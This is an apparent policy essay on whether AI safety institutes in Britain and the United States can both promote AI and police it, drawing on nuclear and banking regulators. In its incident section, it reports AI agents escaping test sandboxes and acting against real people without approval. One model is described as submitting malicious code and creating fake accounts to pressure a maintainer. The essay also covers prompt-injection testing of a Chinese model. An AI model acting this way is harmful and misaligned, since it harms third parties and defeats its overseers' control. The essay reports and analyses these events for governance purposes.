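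Weighing benefits is different from promoting an industry. A regulator could reasonably compare the risk from a reactor with the air pollution from the coal plant it would replace, and still reject the reactor. The deadline is more of a problem, because anyone can check whether a decision took longer than 18 months, while a missed flaw may stay hidden for decades. The order therefore raised the reward for deciding quickly, which, like the task in the earlier example, was already easier to measure.

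The scarcity of experts is another reason to combine the two duties. In the 1950s, congressional staff advised against splitting the AEC, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit qualified people. Few people understood reactors, and the best of them wanted to build reactors. This argument weakened as the industry grew, which suggests that the right arrangement may depend on a technology's age. AI is closer to the early stage. Experts are scarce, and the skills needed to draw out a model's dangerous abilities overlap with those needed to find its useful ones. Where that overlap is large, k could be negative, and a split would weaken both kinds of work.

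### Ranking one duty above the other

Some governments keep both duties in one body but give one of them priority. Parliament has tried several versions of this arrangement with Britain's financial regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority had to consider Britain's competitive position when it made rules. The Treasury later argued that too much concern for competitiveness had contributed to lax supervision, and Parliament dropped the requirement when it replaced the authority in 2013.

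A weaker form of the duty returned in 2023. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, still has their safety and soundness as a primary objective, but it now also has a secondary objective to support the economy's international competitiveness and growth. It must pursue the secondary objective as far as reasonably possible, but only while advancing a primary one. If two rules would protect a bank's customers equally well, it should choose the one that is better for growth, but it cannot accept a weaker bank in exchange for more growth.

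This is like setting a minimum for safety effort in the earlier example. If the government sets the minimum at 0.67 and then raises the reward for promotion to 1.5, safety effort stays at 0.67 and promotion effort rises to 1.17, slightly less than the 1.33 it would reach without the minimum.

It is hard to tell whether the body has met the minimum. Bank supervisors can at least compare a bank's capital with the risks it has taken, but they still have a lot of discretion. When UK regulators abolished the cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023, they argued that it had pushed up fixed salaries and left banks less able to cut costs in a downturn. The City of London wanted the change, and this plausible argument let the regulators present it as good for safety too. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a regulator had put safety first or had found a safety reason for something it was under pressure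 to do.

Ranked duties would be harder to enforce in AI, which has no agreed equivalent of a capital ratio. A law could say that an institute must put safety before adoption, but a minister could not easily check whether it had done enough safety work before turning to adoption.

### How far this applies to institutes that only advise

Most AI safety institutes do not grant licences, so they cannot approve a dangerous model the way the AEC approved the reactor near Detroit. The EU's AI Office is closer to the older agencies that combined promotion and regulation, because it has enforcement powers and also promotes AI. At the other institutes, the conflict mainly affects how staff spend their time and how frankly they report their findings.

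Promoting AI is easier to get credit for than making it safe, because the results are easier to count. Statistical offices publish AI adoption rates to a tenth of a percentage point, and a minister can announce how many companies have signed agreements with an institute, but no one can count the attacks prevented because testers found a weakness early. An institute with a duty to help industry could therefore drift towards that work without anyone deciding that safety mattered less. An institute with only a safety mandate could have a milder version of the same problem if it ran many easily reported standard tests and neglected a new, poorly defined danger.

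Biber's "agency as lobbyist" model, in which one agency comments on another's decisions, fits the institutes best. In the United States, a federal energy commission licensed hydroelectric dams and for years put quick approval ahead of the environment. In 1986 Congress required it to take the comments of fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. A statistical study by J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman found that the commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, especially where those agencies were more involved. The agencies could not block a dam, but the commission was legally required to consider their comments.

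Companies and ministries generally have no such duty towards an AI safety institute, so they can ignore its warnings with few consequences. The institute may also hesitate to warn them. Biber cites evidence that agencies avoid criticising each other openly when doing so would be politically damaging, and an institute has even more reason to be careful if the minister who controls its budget wants good news about AI.

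The AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety is probably the closest historical parallel to an AI safety institute. It was a small group of experts with no power to stop a reactor, and it advised a body that wanted the reactor built. After the Detroit affair, Congress left the AEC whole, but in 1957 it gave the committee a legal basis, made its reports on licensing cases public and required a public hearing on every application. The AEC opposed all three changes but accepted them because they were attached to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

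A government could require an AI safety institute to publish its overall judgment of a model, without the details that would help an attacker, and require the company or ministry concerned to reply.

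## How has Britain's institute moved from safety to security?

No British law requires companies to show their models to the AI Security Institute or anyone to reply to its warnings. Ministers have changed its name, its parent department and the topics it works on, but they have always argued that its work would help Britain adopt AI.

### From building AI to testing it

The taskforce that became the institute was first meant to promote AI. In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government gave it an initial £100 million to help Britain "build and adopt" the next generation of safe AI. The government wanted Britain to have its own expertise in large general-purpose models and to try them out in public services. At that stage, ministers saw safety mainly as a quality they wanted in the AI they hoped to build and buy.

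Seven months later, the government in effect split the taskforce's dual mandate. The new AI Safety Institute took over its testing but not its work on public services, and the emphasis reversed. In the institute's founding paper, the government gave two reasons for having a state testing body. First, AI companies were running most tests of advanced models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Second, tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments have. The government still mentioned adoption, but as a result of safer AI and no longer as a task for the institute's staff.

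Security was part of the institute's job from the start. The founding paper included both safety and security in its scope, and its first list of tests covered weapons and hacking as well as biased answers. The government also suggested that the institute might build tools to look for bias in training data and help set up a way for the public to report harm from AI.

### What the new name changed

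Peter Kyle, science secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the name "AI Security Institute" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter ten days later to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also thought it matched what the public expected of such a body.

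Several of those subjects were on the 2023 list. The main addition was a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He kept loss of control on the agenda, warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

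The main loss was work on bias. Kyle wrote that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department would deal with through other programmes. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to ministers cutting bias from the institute's scope.

The institute kept some of its work on society. In December 2025 it was still publishing research on how chatbots can change political opinions, and found that nearly 10% of people in Britain used systems like chatbots for emotional purposes every week.

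Kyle named the department's work on AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems, as one of the programmes for dealing with bias. He said its purpose was to make sure Britain was "adopting AI safely and responsibly". A department that was also promoting AI therefore became responsible for questions such as whether an AI tool treats job applicants fairly, while the institute kept responsibility for the rarer and more severe dangers. The institute's job became clearer, but its tests now cover fewer of the problems that ordinary users are likely to meet.

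Kyle made the same economic argument as Sunak, that Britain could not seize AI's opportunities without reducing its risks. On the day he announced the institute's new name, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore uses of AI in public services.

### Where the institute sits now

The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, though some out-of-date sources still place it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's fact sheet of 22 July 2026 is the official record of the move, and Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* confirms it. Burnham announced the department's break-up that month, but the institute's own web page for a letter by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still listed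 the old department on 30 November.

The same reorganisation created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines the prime minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. It contains a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 taskforce. The new taskforce leads the government's strategy for AI and aims to "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth, prosperity and public sector transformation".

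According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung became both the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser that autumn. She had previously been the institute's chief technology officer while advising the prime minister on AI, and had worked on economic growth as well as security. Her taskforce title covers only security, so her two current roles fit together more easily than her previous ones. She can bring the testers' findings into the government's strategy early, but the institute may find it harder to criticise a strategy that its vice-chair has helped to shape.

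Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the institute's directors. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, is responsible for it. He attends cabinet and also has a post in the business and science department. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the institute had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts".

Its current budget is harder to establish. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes £500 million of new money in that autumn's Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. But the £500 million also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement gives no separate figure for testing. Sharing a package with national cyber defence may protect the institute's funding, but it also makes cuts to the institute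 harder to see.

### The July 2026 incident

Six days after the government published the fact sheet, the institute had a serious incident of its own. The institute's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had to solve a cyber security challenge. Staff had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to learn what an attacker could do with such agents. On 28 July the security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent had taken action against real people and organisations without approval. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

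In the most severe case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI (2026). The institute found that no real-world harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often.

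The institute published its first report within a week, although Britain had no mandatory system for reporting AI incidents. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute made before resuming most of its testing around the start of October. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, staff tightened limits on the agents' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how the tests were designed. A test with internet access and no filters gives better evidence of what a real attacker could do, but it also makes an accident more likely, and the institute had accepted too much of that risk.

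On 7 September, Narayan (2026) made a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, about this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. He began by saying that the government was determined to seize the benefits of AI for growth, medicine and public services. He then described how agents had escaped from test environments and reached real systems. He implicitly criticised the institute as well as the companies by writing that existing good security practice, along with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents.

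Narayan promised that as Britain invested in using powerful AI, it would "invest in parallel" in understanding and controlling it. He listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a government team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents. He gave no equivalent figure for spending on AI use, so it is hard to check whether the two were growing in parallel. The promise also did not settle which aim comes first if they conflict. In his October speech he went further and called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority", but a speech does not bind officials as the ranked duties in financial law bind a bank regulator.

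### The promise of binding rules

Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised stronger measures, with "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. Two years later, Britain still had no such law.

Ministers came to prefer regulating AI where people use it. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, under laws on matters such as data protection, competition and equality. For example, a health regulator would check an AI tool that a clinic wanted to use. That regulator understands clinics,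 and people can use the underlying model for harmless purposes without waiting for it to receive general approval.

This approach works less well for the dangers the institute studies. Someone who uses a model to design a weapon does not answer to a health regulator, and the regulator may have no authority over the company that trained the model. The incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing and development, before the point of use.

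Members of Parliament were already challenging the voluntary system before those incidents. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief's record of a Commons session, Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that some of those cases were already illegal and that the government would continue to enforce the law. The case is only weak evidence for giving the institute a right to test models, because even testers with full access could not have delayed the release unless someone had the power to stop it.

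The summer's incidents strengthened the critics' case. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. She also called it "a clear conflict of interest" for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to take a lobbying role at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, a public research funder. ARIA is separate from the institute, but the complaint shows how close the few people who advise the state on AI can be to AI companies.

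A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill that month, but ministers avoided committing to one. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported plans to change legislation and take a new approach to incidents. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

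Narayan's October speech unintentionally supported the other side by comparing the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He wanted to show that laws need expert institutions behind them. But the inspectors also had a legal right to enter mills, and the AI Security Institute's experts have no comparable right of entry.

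In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but warns that, while companies cooperate only by choice, the state cannot be sure of testing new models before they come out, of hearing about incidents, or of getting a company to act if the two disagree about safety. Each would need a different power, and the committee listed the lack of legal access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to restrict or halt a model as separate gaps. Parliament could therefore fill one without the others.

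The committee argued that these powers would increase adoption because AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. The survey evidence for that claim is weak, since AI use has grown while public opinion of AI has worsened. The committee's security case is stronger because it does not depend on how the public reacts.

### Would legal powers cost the institute its access?

The main objection to legal powers is that companies now give the institute more than a law could easily demand. To test a model well, testers may need not only a copy of it but also a version without its usual filters, help from the engineers who built it and a frank account of its weaknesses. A company that had to cooperate might do the legal minimum and have lawyers check every answer. Araujo and colleagues similarly argued that companies speak more openly to scientists than to regulators.

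Defenders of the voluntary system can also point to results. Narayan told the Commons in May that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in such tests. Britain would struggle to enforce a demand for access, because most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. Its main threat would be to keep a model off the British market, and a company might choose to stay away, in which case people in Britain would lose access to the model and the institute still would not have tested it.

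Events that autumn exposed the weakness of relying on goodwill. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The White House then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and the institute regained access after 17 days.

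The institute's access depended on more than the companies' attitude, because a foreign government could interrupt it with a request. A British law might not have prevented this. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had a legal duty in Britain and a request from their own government, and they might well have followed the request. But a law would have made it harder for the companies to refuse access and given them a reason to ask Washington for an exception.

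Parliament could also give the institute a right to information without making it a regulator. Britain's air accident investigators can require people to give evidence, but their purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. An AI law could similarly require companies to provide access and report incidents, while a minister or separate regulator held any power to stop a release. Companies might still become more guarded, knowing that the institute's findings could lead to a ban. That risk seems worth taking for access and incident reporting, where the voluntary system has proved limited. The case for a power to stop releases is harder to judge, because companies would have much more to lose from being frank.

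Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, which employs about 12,500 people and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. The institute could develop its testing software into a common standard and help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical services. They acknowledge that widening the mandate in this way would need a political decision, and they warn against overstretching the technical staff or putting the institute in charge of AI in the public sector. Their plan would still give the institute a new dual mandate, because it would be helping an industry grow while setting the standards its firms must meet. It could come under pressure to set standards that many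 British firms could pass.

### The Manchester Compact

The institute gave its strongest public warning so far on 29 November 2026, in a letter from its directors to Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the directors as saying that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were "highly uncertain". They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. They wrote that this possibility had "come a lot closer in recent months" and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

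Part of their evidence came from the institute's own tests. The institute had earlier found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. These results concern hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about whether AI will soon build its own successors.

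The directors' frankness is some evidence that an institute at the centre of government would not keep quiet about bad news. But Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, and he used it the same day to support his own policy. A harder test would be a warning that embarrassed the prime minister, for example about an AI system his government was introducing across the civil service.

On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree while Britain chairs it in 2027. It has four guardrails:

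- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

The last of these combines benefit and restriction in one sentence but gives no guidance on how to choose between them when the same model serves a clinic and an attacker. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee with similar aims, to unlock AI's opportunities and manage it safely. He also gave the institute an international role. It will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and he offered its expertise to other countries and AI companies.

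Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. There is a good case for that order, because the United States and China both belong to the G20 and an agreement there could reach developers that a British law would struggle to control. Narayan argued in October that openly distributed models made it impossible for any country to isolate itself.

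But an international agreement will take time. The G20's leaders do not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. G20 declarations are also not legally binding, so each country would still have to decide how to enforce the principles. The business committee recommended pursuing domestic law and an international convention together, because it thought neither would be sufficient alone. Until Britain has such a law, its institute can check developers only with their consent, even as Burnham asks other governments to accept independent checks.

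## Why did the United States make its institute a contact point for industry?

British ministers narrowed their institute's work to security. The Trump administration kept security testing at the American institute, but also told it to act as industry's main contact in the federal government and to compare American AI with that of rival countries.

### Three mandates for one office

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 mainly to study risk. PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute* describes an office that tried to understand and define the risks of AI systems and advised on reducing them. Companies took part early. More than 280 organisations, including the major AI laboratories, joined its consortium, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

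In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) said it would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. CAISI stayed inside NIST and still had to look for AI abilities that could threaten national security. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that CAISI also had to assess international competition in AI and the adoption of foreign systems.

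MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That was a fair description of the testing, but the office was now also supposed to help the companies whose models it tested.

In October 2026 the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and this time little changed except the vocabulary. The current duties are worded almost the same as the 2025 duties quoted by SSTI, an organisation that follows science and technology policy, except that "SI" has replaced "AI".

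The administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, while researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration applies the term to school programmes and to presidential orders from July 2025, long before the change. By 30 September 2026, the standards agency, NIST, had retitled its general AI page, first published in 2017, *Super intelligence*. The office's new name therefore does not mean that it now tests only systems more intelligent than people.

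The same government website gives a reason for putting industry at the centre of policy: "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain the economic and security rewards. On that view, an office that helps American companies and measures their lead over Chinese ones is already doing security work. This explains why officials might see no conflict between the office's duties, but the argument is incomplete because a company could lead the market with a model that also helps people make weapons.

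### What the current duties are for

NIST lists six duties on the office's page. It refers to "adversaries" without naming a country, but the foreign models in the office's recent assessments are Chinese.

| Duty | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines on making AI systems more secure, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Safety and industry |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Safety |
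| Compare American and adversaries' systems, and assess the adoption of foreign AI | Competition with China |
| Look for weaknesses, hidden back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Safety and competition with China |
| Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the White House science office | Safety and competition with China |
| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, and work for American dominance of international standards | Industry and competition with China |

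The office's safety tests must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. This gives a small staff a clear focus, but leaves less room for risks that nobody has demonstrated yet. The American examples do not include loss of control, which the British government put on its first list of test subjects in 2023. The office has given the subject some attention, since a NIST list of recent work includes practices for handling incidents during model training and evaluation, which is when AI agents escaped from several tests in summer 2026.

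Some of the office's duties support each other. The office has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate AI at the purchasing stage. A buyer could learn from one evaluation both whether a model works well and whether it is secure. The office is also taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives a person. Testers usually measure uplift to learn how much a model would help an attacker, but they could use a similar experiment to measure how much it would help a clinic.

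The duty to resist foreign regulation is much harder to combine with testing. Suppose the office found that an American model gave useful help to someone planning a biological attack. A European regulator could cite the finding to justify strict rules for such models, and the office might then have to argue against those rules. It could accept rules it considers necessary, because its duty is to resist only "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation. But its staff would know that a frank report on an American model could make another part of their job more difficult.

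### Money and leadership

The office receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget was the same in 2024, when it had about a dozen staff. With so few people, the duties compete for staff time even where their aims agree, since a specialist who spends a month comparing Chinese models cannot spend that month testing an American one. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support.

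The office has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over temporarily. An official told reporters that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

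In August, members of Congress began asking why the office had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. ABC News found in November that the office was still not publishing its research, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Under its new name, the office has issued guidance for developers and other testers, but this guidance does not include the office's findings about any particular model.

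### What the office found in a Chinese model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), one of the last assessments before this silence, shows how the office's different duties work together. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The assessment covers the model's general abilities, its skill at hacking, how easily an attacker could take control of it and how well its safeguards worked.

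The office downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. To compare models that had taken different sets of tests, it used item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time.

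GLM-5.2 came out level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
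| Rewriting programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The programming test is useful to buyers because the office wrote it and has kept it private, so developers could not train their models on the questions. Z.ai had claimed GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but the office found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test the office had written.

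The comparison of hacking ability slightly overstates what an ordinary customer can get from American models. The office tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with some of their outer filters off to measure their full abilities. The public versions have those filters on and may refuse some of the same tasks.

The security results were mixed. In one set of tests, the office hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to see whether they could divert a model from its task. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, the model resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American models.

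GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were weaker. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the tests measure only how easily a person could misuse it by writing clever prompts. The office did not test Z.ai's own online service, where the results might have differed.

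A clinic that used GLM-5.2 to sort its email would care most about hidden instructions, because an attacker could use them to steal patients' records. The model's willingness to answer sensitive biological questions mainly endangers people outside the clinic, and might help a doctor who needed an answer that an American model would block. The biology test recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether it was correct, so it cannot show how much a doctor or an attacker would gain.

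The assessment matters commercially because GLM-5.2 can cost as little as a quarter of what Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 costs for similar ability, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Developers can also use it under an open licence. An official warning about its safeguards could lead a company to pay more for an American model. That would be reasonable if the warning concerned a risk to the company itself, but less so if the company merely took "mixed" security results to mean that the model was unsafe for every purpose.

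Parts of the assessment have little to do with safety. It reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and that its market value had risen about tenfold, to $65 billion, since its shares began trading in January 2026. Those figures fall under the office's duty to follow international competition. But the office also reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and was harder to hijack than its open-weight rivals. It would probably have left out those findings if it only wanted to put buyers off Chinese AI.

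A subtler bias could come from which models the office can publicly assess. Anybody can download the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so the office needed no permission to test it. The strongest American models are closed, and the office's access to them depends on agreements with the companies it also serves. Even if every published test was fair, readers could learn more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones.

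### The Super Intelligence Force and the company pact

After AI agents escaped their developers' control in the summer of 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies in September to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The pact gave the testing office no new power over the companies, and by early November the administration had not said how it would check whether they were keeping the promises they had made under it.

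On 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The next day, it emerged that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would become the White House's "AI czar", with broad responsibility for technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). He is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI while also overseeing the intelligence agencies, which inform him about AI's threats.

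*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force demanded that developers of frontier models hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Auditors could examine far more than an office with $10 million a year could, but companies that hire their own auditors may prefer lenient ones. The government could reduce that risk by having the testing office set standards for the auditors or repeat some of their tests.

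The White House has also become more involved with the office. In October, The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the office. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

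By November the arrangement seemed looser than that plan. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the article that ABC News carried, that the White House had asked the office's staff to report to it informally. This changed who could give the staff instructions and who would see their findings first, but the office remained part of the Commerce Department, with the same budget and published duties.

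Critics fear that officials could now alter or tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the office more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Findings that reach the president's advisers quickly are more likely to affect a decision, but if the office doesn't publish them, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened them.

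### Three bills in Congress

The reporting lines could change again because no statute fixes them. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do |
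|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

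Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes heavier duties for larger developers, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version defined a "frontier developer" as a company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years counted as "large" and had to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.

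The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), focused on catastrophic risks, which it defined as those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. These thresholds spare small companies the cost of regulation, but they also exclude harms that affect many people slightly, such as poor advice from a medical model.

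Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The original would have overridden some state laws on AI. The revised bill, like the other two proposals, would leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make releasing an advanced model something like licensing a nuclear reactor. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the main change would be legal. A company would know which body decided on its model and under what authority, and a later president could not abandon the system without Congress.

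The SAFE AI Act draft, from two Democrats and one Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before they released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI, the draft's name for the testing office, could order a company to limit the growth of its models' capabilities and to keep a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

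The present office would gain most from the SAFE AI Act, which would turn it from an adviser into a regulator with inspectors. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR acts, outside organisations would do much of the testing. The office could still usefully set the tests and check the testers, as it could with the Super Intelligence Force's auditors, but its influence would depend on its relationship with the new regulator.

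A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the office to track how well AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill would not give the office power to stop anything it found. Like the bills to regulate frontier AI, it would lapse unless Congress passed it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

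Making the office a regulator would worsen the conflict among its duties unless Congress also rewrote them. The office would limit American companies while trying to protect them from excessive limits abroad, and a company that disliked one of its orders could quote the office's own objections to foreign rules. Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, would also repeat part of the arrangement that Congress ended when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

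### Is the industry-facing mandate a good one?

Supporters of the current mandate can argue, as defenders of Britain's voluntary system do, that companies are more open with a partner than with a regulator. Having one main contact also saves companies from arranging separate tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. Small developers, which have few lawyers or security staff, would benefit most.

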